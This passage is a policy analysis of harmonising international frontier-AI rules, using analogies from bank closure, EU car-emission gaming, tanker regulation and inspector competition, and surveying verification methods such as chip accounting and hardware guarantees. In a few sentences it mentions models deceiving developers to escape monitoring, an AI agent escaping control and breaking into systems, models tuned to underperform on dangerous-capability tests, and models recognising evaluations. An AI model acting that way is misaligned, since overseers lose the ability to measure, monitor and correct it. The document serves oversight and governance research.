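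If both countries set a common requirement of 40, their banks follow the same rule but take very different risks. The strict country's bank would lose 5 on average by gambling, so it doesn't gamble. The lenient country's bank would gain 5 on average, so it does.

Banks that expect a rescue can take business from more careful banks abroad, whose profits fall. Acharya assumes that central banks care somewhat about the owners of their domestic banks. A strict central bank may therefore become more lenient to protect those owners, and both countries can end up with the worst policy. Acharya calls this a "regression toward the worst closure policy".

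Stopping or punishing an AI lab that fails an inspection corresponds to closing a failed bank. Two of Acharya's assumptions hold well for AI, since labs sell to many of the same customers without relocating and governments care how their own labs do. The comparison is weaker on risk, because a bank's gamble mostly involves money, which regulators can count, while nobody can yet measure the risk of a training run in the same way.

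The months-of-delay example gives a similar result. In it, a common rule delays each lab by 4.5 months. Each month of lead is worth 0.25 months to a lab, and each month behind subtracts 0.5 months. With an expected sanction of 6 months in both jurisdictions, two labs that trust each other both obey, because cheating would gain either of them only 5.6 months. If B's government then halves its lab's expected sanction to 3 months, B's lab cheats. A's lab now expects to fall 4.5 months behind if it obeys, so cheating would gain it 6.75 months. That exceeds its 6-month expected sanction, so it cheats too, even though A's government has changed nothing.

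A's government could restore compliance by raising the chance of the 24-month penalty from 25 percent to a little over 28 percent. But its lab would then fall behind a rival that breaks the rule, so ministers might well prefer to relax enforcement. B's lab takes no precautions under the identical rule, but it would have obeyed an openly weaker rule of 1.5 months, since breaking that rule could gain it at most 2.25 months.

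This is a serious argument specifically against giving every country the same written rule. Acharya's lenient country needs the stricter written rule but is the least likely to adopt one. A minimum standard would allow it to adopt a stricter rule but give it no reason to.

### The European standard for car emissions

The European Union announced a common carbon dioxide standard for new cars in 2007 and made it binding in 2015. Each manufacturer had to reduce the average emissions of the cars it sold to 130 grams per kilometre, with an easier target for makers of heavier cars. The EU aimed to cut average emissions by 18 percent. But it left testing to national authorities, and a manufacturer needed approval from only one of them to sell a model in every member state.

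In *Abatement strategies and the cost of environmental regulation*, Mathias Reynaert (2021) studied the European car market from 1998 to 2011 and found that official emission ratings fell by 14 percent after the announcement. The drop came from reported improvements in technology, which were twice as fast as before, and not from selling smaller cars or changing prices. In a summary of the same research, Reynaert (2020) reports that only 30 percent of the extra improvement occurred on the road and attributes the other 70 percent to gaming. He estimates that real emissions fell by 5 percent.

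*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) measured the gap between cars' performance in the laboratory and on the road. According to the Cato Institute's summary of the paper, the gap averaged more than 50 percent for 2014 models, and about 65 percent of the measured gains in fuel economy since the policy began were false. The missing emission cuts were worth $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, if a ton of carbon costs society $40.

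Reynaert and Sallee find in simulations that car buyers usually gained on balance from manufacturers' gaming, even when it fooled them, because manufacturers saved money and passed much of it on through lower prices. The harm fell on everyone exposed to climate change. A lab that gamed a safety test could likewise offer its customers a cheaper or earlier model, and those customers would have little reason to complain.

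A common rule can also favour domestic firms through its drafting, before anyone enforces it. When the standard was drafted, Germany, whose manufacturers make heavier cars, lobbied for targets that rose steeply with weight, while France and Italy wanted the same target for every car. Reynaert calculates that a flat target would have cut real emissions by 11 percent, even with the gaming. A post for the Centre for Competition Policy (2015) makes a similar point about nitrogen oxides, describing a simulation in which Europe had adopted the American limits of the 1990s and diesel cars became as rare in Europe as in the United States.

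National authorities' share of the blame for the gaming is harder to establish. The European Parliament blamed enforcement failures on car-producing member states. The campaign group Transport & Environment made a stronger accusation in *The true scandal of Dieselgate is regulatory capture, T&E says*, claiming that national regulators competed for business by offering laxer tests because testing bodies got most of their revenue from car companies. That incentive certainly existed, but supporting the accusation would require evidence that manufacturers with lenient authorities gamed more than others. Reynaert's figures cover the whole market and don't show this.

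Since September 2020, EU Regulation 2018/858 has allowed the European Commission to test cars itself, order recalls throughout the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle, so a lenient approval in one country is no longer final. National authorities still approve new models, but they must also inspect a minimum number of cars already on the market.

### Whether the common standard caused the gaming

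The gap between laboratory and road results became large and kept growing only once the policy was in place, when low ratings had become valuable and manufacturers produced them. Researchers used the same comparison for older and newer cars, so the timing counts against the objection that manufacturers had always flattered their cars in the laboratory and the standard merely gave researchers a reason to look.

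This doesn't show that uniform rules caused the cheating. Separate French and German standards based on the same laboratory test would have rewarded the same tricks. Volkswagen also cheated on American nitrogen oxide tests, which a single federal agency enforced. In Europe, though, manufacturers could choose which authority approved a car, and one approval let them sell it across the whole market. Researchers can't isolate the effect of this arrangement because no similar group of countries uses the same test without recognizing each other's approvals.

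The car case is strong evidence that a binding standard with a weak test produces large-scale gaming, but only suggestive evidence that dividing enforcement among governments with a stake in the outcome made the gaming worse.

### Securities rules that widened the differences

Stock markets allow a better comparison. In 2003 and 2004 the EU adopted two directives, one against insider trading and market manipulation and the other requiring listed companies to disclose more. Member states wrote them into national law at different times, often only because their parliamentary procedures differed. *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (2016), by Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz, uses those dates to compare countries that had the new rules with countries that didn't yet. The second group showed what would probably have happened in the first without the rules.

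The main measure was liquidity, or how easily investors can trade a share without moving its price. Liquidity improved significantly after the directives took effect. It improved more in countries that implemented them strictly and in those that already had a record of strict securities regulation. Countries that started with weak regulation did not catch up, and the differences between countries grew.

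Common text therefore had benefits, despite what the tax and bank models might suggest, but it did not produce common results. Cremer and Gahvari's theory would predict that the weaker countries relaxed enforcement in response to the directives, but Christensen and colleagues do not show that they did. Those countries may just have continued with the regulators they already had.

A country that enforces insider trading rules gets a more liquid stock market at home, while one that enforces limits on carbon dioxide from cars bears most of the cost and shares the benefit with the world. AI safety rules resemble both cases. If a government lets its own lab run unsafe tests, its own hospitals or banks may be among the first harmed, which gives it a reason to enforce the rules even if no other government does. That reason is weaker when the harm would fall mostly abroad, or when ministers think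 losing the AI race is the greater danger.

### Inspectors that compete for customers

Governments often leave inspection to private firms, and competition between them can weaken enforcement even within a single jurisdiction. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed about 28 million vehicle emission tests carried out by more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State, under one set of rules and one state regulator. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

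The state restricted what facilities could charge, so they could compete on little besides convenience and leniency. Drivers chose where to go, so a strict inspector mostly lost them to a laxer one. More competition improved the service in the sense that it made passing easier, which is what drivers wanted.

Under the White House Accord, each of the six companies chooses its own outside auditor. An AI auditor would depend more on each customer than a New York garage that inspects cars does. A garage that fails one car loses one driver, while an auditor with three laboratories as clients could lose a third of its income by failing one of them. Unlike the garages, AI auditors can compete on price and have a reputation to protect, since a laboratory gains little from the approval of a firm that nobody believes. But reputation works only if outsiders eventually learn which audits were poor. Having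 a public body assign evaluators would remove the laboratory's choice and most of the pressure on auditors to be lenient.

### Who would enforce a common AI rule

The cases differ in how widely one lenient authority's decision applies. In the car market, one authority's approval was enough for all of Europe. If a firm needs to satisfy every authority separately, a lenient one can't protect it from the others, so an authority has much less to gain by being lenient.

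The EU has avoided the car industry's problem for the most capable AI models because the Commission alone enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can't get a more lenient regulator for these duties by moving its European office from Paris to Dublin. Under EU privacy law, by contrast, the Irish regulator supervises many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. National authorities still enforce most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as systems that screen job applicants, so countries could still compete by enforcing those rules leniently.

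Because the Commission alone enforces those duties, the 27 member states can't undercut one another. But if the Commission holds back, to help a European developer or to avoid a trade dispute with the United States, no member state can step in to enforce them.

From 2027, California and New York will enforce similar frontier AI laws of their own. California has more to lose than New York from strict enforcement, because several leading developers are based there. But a large developer covered by both laws can't use lenient enforcement in California as a defence in New York. A national law enforced only by federal officials would end this overlap, and how strictly the rule was enforced across the country would then depend on one administration's attitude to the industry.

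The United States and China have no central enforcer or overlapping enforcers between them, and the bank model fits their situation better than the tax model. Both governments treat their leading developers as strategic assets. Supporters of the November chip rule, for example, spoke of protecting an American lead. Suppose inspectors in one country found that a domestic developer had exceeded a common limit by a third. Punishing the developer would give the other country an advantage, while ignoring the breach would do the government no harm unless someone found out. Officials could delay action without lying by asking for more information until the training run had finished.

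Many in the West doubt that China could have an independent AI regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the current rules for generative AI, is also the office of a Communist Party commission, and Chinese courts can't force the Party to act against a company it wants to protect. This is a good reason to distrust a Chinese certificate of compliance on its own, but not to assume that China wouldn't enforce the rules. In 2020 and 2021, the same system stopped the share offering of Ant Group, one of the country's most valuable companies, and fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. China's CFC-11 inspections are another example of enforcement.

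China's record suggests that enforcement there depends on what its leaders want, and they might want to restrain a developer whose systems they could not control. Politics can also affect American enforcement, since the officials who run export controls answer to a president who opposes global AI rules. Each government would have reason to doubt the other's inspectors, even if a treaty required both regulators to be independent.

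## Which parts of the rules to make uniform

A rule on frontier training has six parts: a trigger that decides which runs it covers, a duty for those runs, a method of measurement, a reporting format, an evaluator who checks the lab's work, and a sanction. Uniformity can reduce cheating in some of these parts and increase it in others, so governments can standardize some parts without adopting a single worldwide rulebook. For example, governments that doubt each other's inspectors could still agree on how to count a FLOP.

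### The six parts of a training rule

Measurement and reporting rules are the safest to make uniform, because a common method adds little to the burden that tempts a lab to cheat. A common compute threshold also requires a common way of counting compute. Suppose two countries both set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but only one of them counts fine-tuning. A lab that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the original training run and 4 × 10^25 for fine-tuning exceeds the threshold only in that country.

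Small differences in wording can have the same effect on incident reports. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of legislative proposals from the company, and *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, define a "critical safety incident" almost identically. Both include theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters), harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. But Anthropic's definition requires death or injury for loss of control to count, a condition absent from the bill's July text. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and broke into a company's systems without hurting anyone, that would be a loss of control under the bill but not under Anthropic's definition.

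If the rules take effect at the same threshold in every country, labs can't avoid them by training where the threshold is higher. But any trick a lab finds for staying under the threshold in one country will then work in all the others.

The duty accounts for most of the cost, so it is the part most likely to tempt labs to cheat if it is made uniform and governments set it too high. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds a practical objection in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He warns that under a rigid list of safety requirements, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95 percent of a company's compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. He says Anthropic has seen this repeatedly with its own voluntary policies. The 95 percent figure reads more like an impression than a measurement, and AI companies have an obvious interest in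 flexible duties. Still, a worldwide list would spread any such mistake to every lab, and a treaty is harder to correct than a company policy.

Some duties are already converging. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that four measures recur in American and foreign rules for frontier developers, and that the American state bills that became law were modest and mirror existing industry practice. Labs would probably obey a common rule made of such measures, but Downs and colleagues warn against taking such easy compliance as evidence about deeper rules.

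Governments could set common qualifications for evaluators and still license several of them, so that no single inspector's mistakes went uncaught.

Sanctions are the part of the rules least suited to identical wording. If country A's inspectors catch half of all breaches and country B's catch a quarter, a 12-month penalty in both produces an expected sanction of 6 months in A but only 3 in B. B would need a 24-month penalty to match A.

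### Four forms of common rule

The table compares four legal forms on four tests: whether labs can still gain by moving, how demanding the rule can be, how easily outsiders can check compliance, and how willing governments would be to join.

| Form | Arbitrage between members | Depth | Ease of checking | Willingness to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | None from the written rule | Whatever the most reluctant member accepts | Easiest, with one question for everyone | Lowest, since nobody may add to the rule |
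| Minimum standard | Possible wherever a member exceeds the minimum | The minimum, and more where members choose it | Easy for the minimum, harder above it | Higher for strict governments |
| Mutual recognition | High unless the rules are about equally strict | The weakest rule that members recognise | Hard, since someone must compare different rules | High among governments with similar laws |
| Phased or differentiated duties | Possible while members have different deadlines | Shallow at first, deeper later | Depends on how many deadlines apply at once | Highest at the start |

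A shared minimum can lead to cheating that an identical rule would prevent, as the earlier example of jurisdictions A and B shows. A's rule delays a lab by 2 months and B's by 8, moving adds 3, and the expected sanction for cheating is equivalent to 6. An identical rule of 5 months led both labs to obey. Suppose the two governments instead agree on a minimum of 5, and B keeps its rule of 8. B's lab now loses 8 months if it obeys at home, 8 if it moves and only 6 if it cheats, so it cheats. Before the agreement, it would have moved to A and lost only 5 months, but the minimum removes that advantage without easing B's rule. A strict government that joins a minimum standard may therefore have to strengthen its enforcement at the same time or relax its own rule.

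Mutual recognition can weaken precautions without causing any rule-breaking. If B accepts compliance with A's rule, B's lab can follow A's 2-month rule without moving to A. Both labs then obey the law but take only 2 months' worth of precautions. If A and B first agree on a minimum of 5 months and then recognise each other's rules, B's lab can follow A's new 5-month rule at home, and both labs obey. The result is the same as under identical text, although B formally keeps its stricter law.

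Amodei suggests a similar combination in his essay. He proposes a coalition of democracies in which companies could follow "compatible standards" while each country keeps full authority over its own affairs. He does not say who would decide whether two standards are compatible, and mutual recognition depends on that decision.

Phased duties start light and become stricter on set dates, while differentiated duties give some countries or companies lighter terms. The ozone treaty combined the two, and smugglers exploited the gap between rich and poor countries' deadlines. If every country tightened its rule on the same day, labs would never gain by moving to another country. Governments could also test their inspectors on a 2-month rule before relying on them to enforce a 5-month one. For countries whose laws differ widely, a minimum that starts low and rises everywhere at once seems the most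 promising of these forms, provided sanctions rise with it.

### Why tanker owners obeyed one rule and broke another

The best evidence on which rules people follow comes from the oil tanker rules mentioned earlier. The treaty that required separate ballast tanks also limited how much oil a captain could discharge. Mitchell (1994), in *Regime Design Matters*, found "dramatically higher" compliance with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits. Both rules applied to the same countries in the same period, and owners had strong financial reasons to break either, so he attributes the difference to how the rules worked.

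Before regulation, tanker crews who had delivered their cargo filled some tanks with seawater for balance, washed out others, and pumped the oily mixture overboard before the next port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the oil left in an average tanker's tanks at 400 tons a voyage, or 0.4 percent of its cargo. The treaty's strictest limit on discharges was one 15,000th of cargo capacity, which is less than 7 tons for a ship carrying 100,000 tons. A captain who obeyed it had to keep more than 98 percent of the leftover oil on board.

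The discharge limits were difficult to enforce. Outside the 50-mile coastal zone, a ship could discharge no more than 60 liters per mile. Patrols had to catch violations at sea, and the country where the ship was registered (the flag state) then had to prosecute. Duruigbo (2001) reports in *Multinational Corporations and Compliance with International Regulations Relating to the Petroleum Industry* that flag states acted on only 17 percent of 300 cases referred by North Sea countries. Szepes, in *MARPOL 73/78*, describes what appears to be the same Dutch study and adds that only 6 percent of the reported violations led to convictions and fines.

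The equipment rule avoided these problems because any port could check a ship for the tanks and detain it without waiting for the flag state. Mitchell gives two more reasons for the rule's success: governments could use inspection systems they already had, and the rule prevented violations instead of only punishing them afterwards.

Cost can't explain the difference in compliance. Mitchell reports that the tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful handling of leftover oil could save $17,000 a voyage. That saving may not have reached the people who decided what to pump overboard, since independent tanker owners often carried oil that belonged to someone else. Even so, owners complied much better with the tank rule, which clearly cost them money.

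The study is strong because it compares two rules within one treaty, but it can't separate the effects of the four reasons.

Oil companies supported the discharge limits because they were cheaper, and most shipping countries objected to the tanks. They gave in largely because the United States was proposing double hulls, which would have cost even more. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, also credits the change to the United States, which had more power than Britain, taking over leadership from it after more than 15 years of failed policies. Governments regulating AI may not have 15 years to learn which of their rules fail.

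A cap on the compute used in a training run resembles the discharge limits. A lab can break the cap on any day, and most of the evidence is in its own records. A duty to keep large groups of chips in registered facilities is closer to the ballast tank requirement, because an inspector who finds 5,000 chips in an unregistered building can establish a violation without knowing what they were computing. But registering a building doesn't make a model safe in the way that a ballast tank keeps oil out of the water. Equipment rules could help governments enforce limits on training, but wouldn't replace those limits.

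### What should trigger the duties

Compute is known before training starts, and it depends on physical equipment that others can count. But it measures the effort that went into a model rather than what the model can do.

Capability tests measure the danger more directly. They come too late to determine whether a run should start, but a rule could require them at intervals during training. A lab could also tune its model to do badly on tests for dangerous skills.

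Auditors already check companies' revenue and spending, an advantage the tanker rule shared. But a small company can build a dangerous model, and a government laboratory may have no revenue and a secret budget. A large company could also divide its spending among subsidiaries unless the rule counted them together.

Anthropic proposes covering developers that build models needing more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that earns $400 million and spends $900 million would be exempt, however large its model. The exemption spares small companies paperwork, but it also gives states and investors that want to avoid the rules a reason to keep a laboratory just below both amounts.

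The compute figure in this proposal matches the EU's and is a tenth of California's. Anthropic called California's figure, 10^26, an acceptable starting point when it endorsed SB 53, but warned that some powerful models might fall below it.

### The incentive to stop just below a threshold

When a rule imposes the whole duty at a single threshold, a lab just above it can avoid the duty by making its training run slightly smaller or by lying about the run's size. If the duty instead grows with the size of the run, slightly shrinking or underreporting the run gains the lab less.

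In an invented example, a sharp rule delays any lab whose run exceeds the threshold by 5 months. A graduated rule adds a quarter of a month for every 10% by which the run exceeds the threshold, up to the same 5 months. Shrinking a run by 10% of the threshold is as bad for the lab as half a month's delay, and the expected sanction for lying is equivalent to 3 months' delay. The table gives the lab's losses in months of delay.

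| Planned run | Cost of shrinking to the threshold | Cost of obeying the sharp rule | Choice | Cost of obeying the graduated rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times the threshold | 2 | 5 | Shrink | 1 | Obey |
| 1.8 times the threshold | 4 | 5 | Lie | 2 | Obey |
| 3 times the threshold | 10 | 5 | Lie | 5 | Lie |

The first two labs would obey the graduated rule, but the third would not. Any lab planning a run more than 2.2 times the threshold would still lie, because the delay would exceed the expected sanction. Graduated duties therefore help most with runs near the threshold. The largest runs, which may be the most dangerous, still need stronger enforcement. Inspectors would also have to measure the size of each run, not just whether it crossed a single threshold.

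Even a well-placed threshold goes out of date, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, well below California's threshold, and about 6 × 10^24 in four years, below Europe's too. The halving rate is only an illustration, but any steady improvement eventually has the same effect.

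Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the original run. A law can count a developer's own post-training toward a compute limit, as California's does, but two companies that split the training might both stay under the limit. Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it work longer on each question, which doesn't add to its training compute.

Lawmakers can respond by reviewing the threshold often. Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year and suggests that a capability threshold may be needed later. With compute needs halving each year, a threshold set correctly at one annual review would be twice as high as it should be by the next. Frequent updates are harder under an international rule if every member has to approve each change, so a treaty would need a faster process for updating the threshold than for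 rewriting the duties it imposes.

### Anthropic's framework and MIRI's agreement

Anthropic's framework would let developers keep training. Covered companies would test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any internal models substantially riskier than those they sell. An agency could fine a company or block its further releases if the company skipped the required work or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe.

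Each company would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator. To prevent companies from choosing the most generous one, the framework suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, especially when the stakes are high. Suppose three of ten licensed evaluators are lenient. A company that chooses its own evaluator can always get a lenient one, but under random assignment the chance is 30 percent. If two evaluators are assigned, the chance that both are lenient is under 7 percent. But random assignment is optional in the framework, so a government could adopt every firm requirement and still let each company choose.

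The framework is mainly for the US federal government, and Anthropic encourages other governments to adapt it. If they did, their laws would be similar but not uniform.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, has a much deeper proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The 200-billion-parameter model from the first section, at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, is 24 times over MIRI's limit, so nobody could train it, whereas Anthropic's proposal would let a large developer train it with duties to test and report.

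MIRI's agreement also includes a rule like the one on tanker equipment. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At the H100 speed used earlier, 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a single hidden cluster of that size could hardly break the ban. But it could reach 10^22 FLOP in about 15 days, so the chip limit would do much less to stop unapproved runs in the middle range. A hundred such clusters could reach 10^24 FLOP in the same 15 days if they could share the work efficiently, which would be difficult over ordinary connections.

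Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed limit becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. They would let governments change the thresholds and would also restrict research into better algorithms. The research restriction has the same weakness as the discharge limits, because a few people working on algorithms leave much less for an inspector to find than a building full of chips does.

Only a very large expected sanction would deter cheating on a rule this demanding. Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the agreement soon. They offer it as an end goal, with a staged version that leads up to it.

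The LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests starting with a much smaller step, a minimum wait between each lab's frontier model releases. The wait would grow after each release, for example by two weeks, until it reached a ceiling such as 12 weeks. A lab that had been releasing a model every six weeks would wait 8, 10 and then 12 weeks, so its next three models would take 30 weeks instead of 18. If one lab broke the agreement, the others could shorten their waits again.

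Release dates are public, so anyone could check compliance. No lab would have to give up much at any one step, which reduces the temptation to cheat early on. But the plan limits releases, not training. A lab could obey it while training larger models and using them for its own research, gaining a lead that its rivals couldn't see.

### Who may write a shared standard

The post suggests that labs could arrange this slowdown without governments, but that might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts usually weigh the harms of an agreement between competitors against its benefits, but ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. A promise by rival labs to stop developing or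 releasing models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs then pause work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but the labs also have little reason to trust each other. A formal agreement carries the highest risk. Separate contracts between each lab and the same auditor are easier to defend, though one lab's failed test would still hold back its competitors. Features such as verification and consequences for defectors would make labs keep their promises, but they would also help prove an illegal agreement.

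Safety may not be a good defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' defence that competing on price would endanger the public. Felstead thinks courts might treat AI more leniently because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders, but a company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages.

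A statute would largely solve the problem, since a company that obeys a legal duty isn't conspiring with its competitors. This suggests that governments should set any limits on training or release, while labs can probably help develop common measurements and reporting formats at fairly low legal risk. The signatories of the White House Accord, who have promised to develop shared standards, would take a greater risk if those standards included agreed delays.

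Governments also have reason not to leave the technical details to companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that a framework proposed by OpenAI describes how it would override state laws in far more detail than it describes its measurement methods, threshold definitions or assessors. Those unfinished parts would determine whether anyone could detect a breach.

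It also matters which governments join first. Amodei would begin with democracies, share chips among them, deny chips to adversaries, and admit other countries as they meet the coalition's standards. Scher and colleagues would make the United States and China the first members of a governing council. Democracies would probably agree on a text more easily, but their rule would leave out China, the strongest competitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If that is right, a rule that delayed American labs by five months would use up most of their lead, and their government would have a strong reason to stop enforcing it.

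## How compliance could be verified

A government tempted to go easy on its own labs will assume that its rival is tempted too. Neither is likely to restrain its labs on the basis of the other's reports, so each will want evidence it can check for itself. That evidence has to show whether declared training runs obey the rules, whether a country uses its declared chips only as it says, and whether it has undeclared projects.

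*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides the problem in much the same way. So does *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) by Scher, one of the researchers behind MIRI's draft agreement. Of the 28 mechanisms it catalogs, eight look for covert projects, 12 apply to organisations that have declared themselves, and five concern declared chips. The other three try to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading, which Scher doesn't count as verification in the usual sense. The paper is about a ban on certain AI research, but many of the mechanisms would also work for a limit on training.

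The table compares the main methods. None of them answers all three questions.

| Method | What it observes | Readiness | What rivals could learn | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Production, sales and location of AI chips | Feasible while few firms make them | The size of each country's stock | Chips sold before tracking began; what any chip computes |
| Satellite and energy data | Large buildings, cooling equipment, power use | Available now | Little that is secret | Small sites; the kind of work inside |
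| Data-center inspection | Hardware, cabling and power on site | Possible once governments agree on access | Capacity and layout | Sites that nobody has declared |
| Sensors on chips and networks | Electrical current or data traffic | Research stage | Depends on who analyses the data | Work that looks much like permitted work |
| Hardware-based guarantees | A signed record of what each chip did | Needs research and an agreed design | Little, if the design is sound | Older chips without the feature |
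| Embedded evaluators | Code, experiments, tests and staff discussions | Possible now if the lab cooperates | Research methods and plans | Work outside the lab's own systems |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know | Ready now | Whatever staff disclose | Projects with few and loyal staff |

### Checking a declared run

If a lab reports that it trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and ran the required safety tests, an inspector has to check both the figure and the tests.

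Inspectors could check the figure by repeating part of the training. The lab keeps records of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data it used. Inspectors choose a few intervals, run them again and compare the results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this kind of proof of training as still needing research and development. The method also threatens the lab's secrecy, because whoever repeats the work needs its code and data. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the work on small computer clusters of a kind that doesn't exist yet. Both sides could physically secure these clusters, so that inspectors would learn only whether the results match.

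Inspecting a lab's code is a simpler way to check compliance. Scher suggests that an AI system could screen the code and experiment logs and pass on only what bears on compliance, such as a finding that a program contains a prohibited training method. Human inspectors would then see few of the lab's secrets, but they would have to know that every required screening took place and that the AI was reliable.

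To verify the tests, governments could place evaluators inside the lab full time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An evaluator on site can watch staff prepare a test and ask why they dropped a difficult question, which someone who reads only the final report can't do. The evaluators would need to answer to a public body, because a lab that chooses and pays its own evaluators gives them a reason to be lenient.

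Even an honest evaluator can't prove that a model is safe. Scher points out that nobody can currently establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, and that models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. A worrying result is therefore much stronger evidence than a reassuring one. Baker and colleagues add that confirming compliance with a technical rule, such as a compute limit, doesn't show that the rule achieves its purpose.

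### Checking what declared chips do

A lab can report one run accurately and leave out another. To find the missing one, inspectors can compare the work a data center has declared with the work it could have done. Imagine that a lab has 30,000 H100 chips in a registered building for 90 days. At the speed used in earlier examples, they could perform:

30,000 × (4.9 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

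If the lab declares only the run of 8 × 10^25, about 3 × 10^25 remains unexplained. The chips may have been idle, serving customers, or training a second model at about three times Europe's threshold.

Power meters could show inspectors whether the chips were idle. Distinguishing training from serving customers takes finer measurements, and research on these is at an early stage. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports promising results from tests on a single chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) examines the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and aims to avoid relying on a processor that both sides would have to trust. Another option is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, since large training runs need faster links than serving customers does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements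 About AI Development* (2025) describes this option as promising and probably possible with existing technology, but warns of numerous drawbacks.

Hardware-based guarantees would rely on a small security processor attached to each AI chip, which would record what the chip did and sign the record so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. In principle, a lab could prove that it stayed under a limit without showing anyone its code. Cloud companies already use a weaker version to reassure customers who share their machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a substantial but narrowing gap between that version and one that could withstand a foreign government with physical access to the chips.

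The United States and China would also have to trust the same device. In *Part III* of their study of such guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) doubt that existing commercial designs would satisfy suspicious governments, because chipmakers hurry products to market and a weakness in a design can be deliberate. They suggest that rivals could develop a new design together and justify every choice to each other. If that proved impossible, each chip could carry two security processors, one from each side, and lock itself if their outputs differed. They hope this would add about 10 percent to the cost of a chip instead of 5.

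Inspectors would then have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample would include at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. With 100 altered devices, the chance falls to about 10 percent, so the inspections would probably miss tampering on that smaller scale.

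None of this would help with the millions of chips that companies have already installed. Under MIRI's agreement, Scher and colleagues would have owners switch off any group of chips about which inspectors can't get enough assurance, and inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. This needs no new technology, and it gives a country that wants to keep using its chips a reason to accept better monitoring.

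### Looking for undeclared projects

Scher considers secret data centers the most difficult challenge, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It examines the facility size at which each kind of control stops working. As the compute needed for a violation shrinks, inspectors can still monitor declared chips and a registry can still track new ones. Existing hidden sites get steadily harder to find, however, because smaller buildings look more like any other and there are more of them to check. The eight proposed agreements compared in the paper give less attention to finding such sites than to monitoring known ones.

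New chips are easier to track because their production depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors with access to these companies could count nearly every new chip as it left the factory.

Older chips are already scattered. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which used public sources to locate facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Epoch looked only for large sites and had no power to demand records, so governments could do much better. But their count would have to be extremely accurate, because an error of 1 percent in the world total is about 200,000 chips. If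 those were as fast as H100s, they could carry out seven 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each at the same time.

Satellite images can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts (enough for roughly 10,000 H100s), but may miss smaller ones. The 26,000-chip run in the earlier example needed 37 megawatts, so it would probably be visible. A 10-megawatt site would need nearly eight months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold, but only 24 days for 10^25 FLOP and less than three days for 10^24, the level at which MIRI would ban training altogether. Satellites would therefore work fairly well for verifying compliance with a rule at California's threshold, but would hardly help with a much stricter one. The images also don't show what the computers inside are doing.

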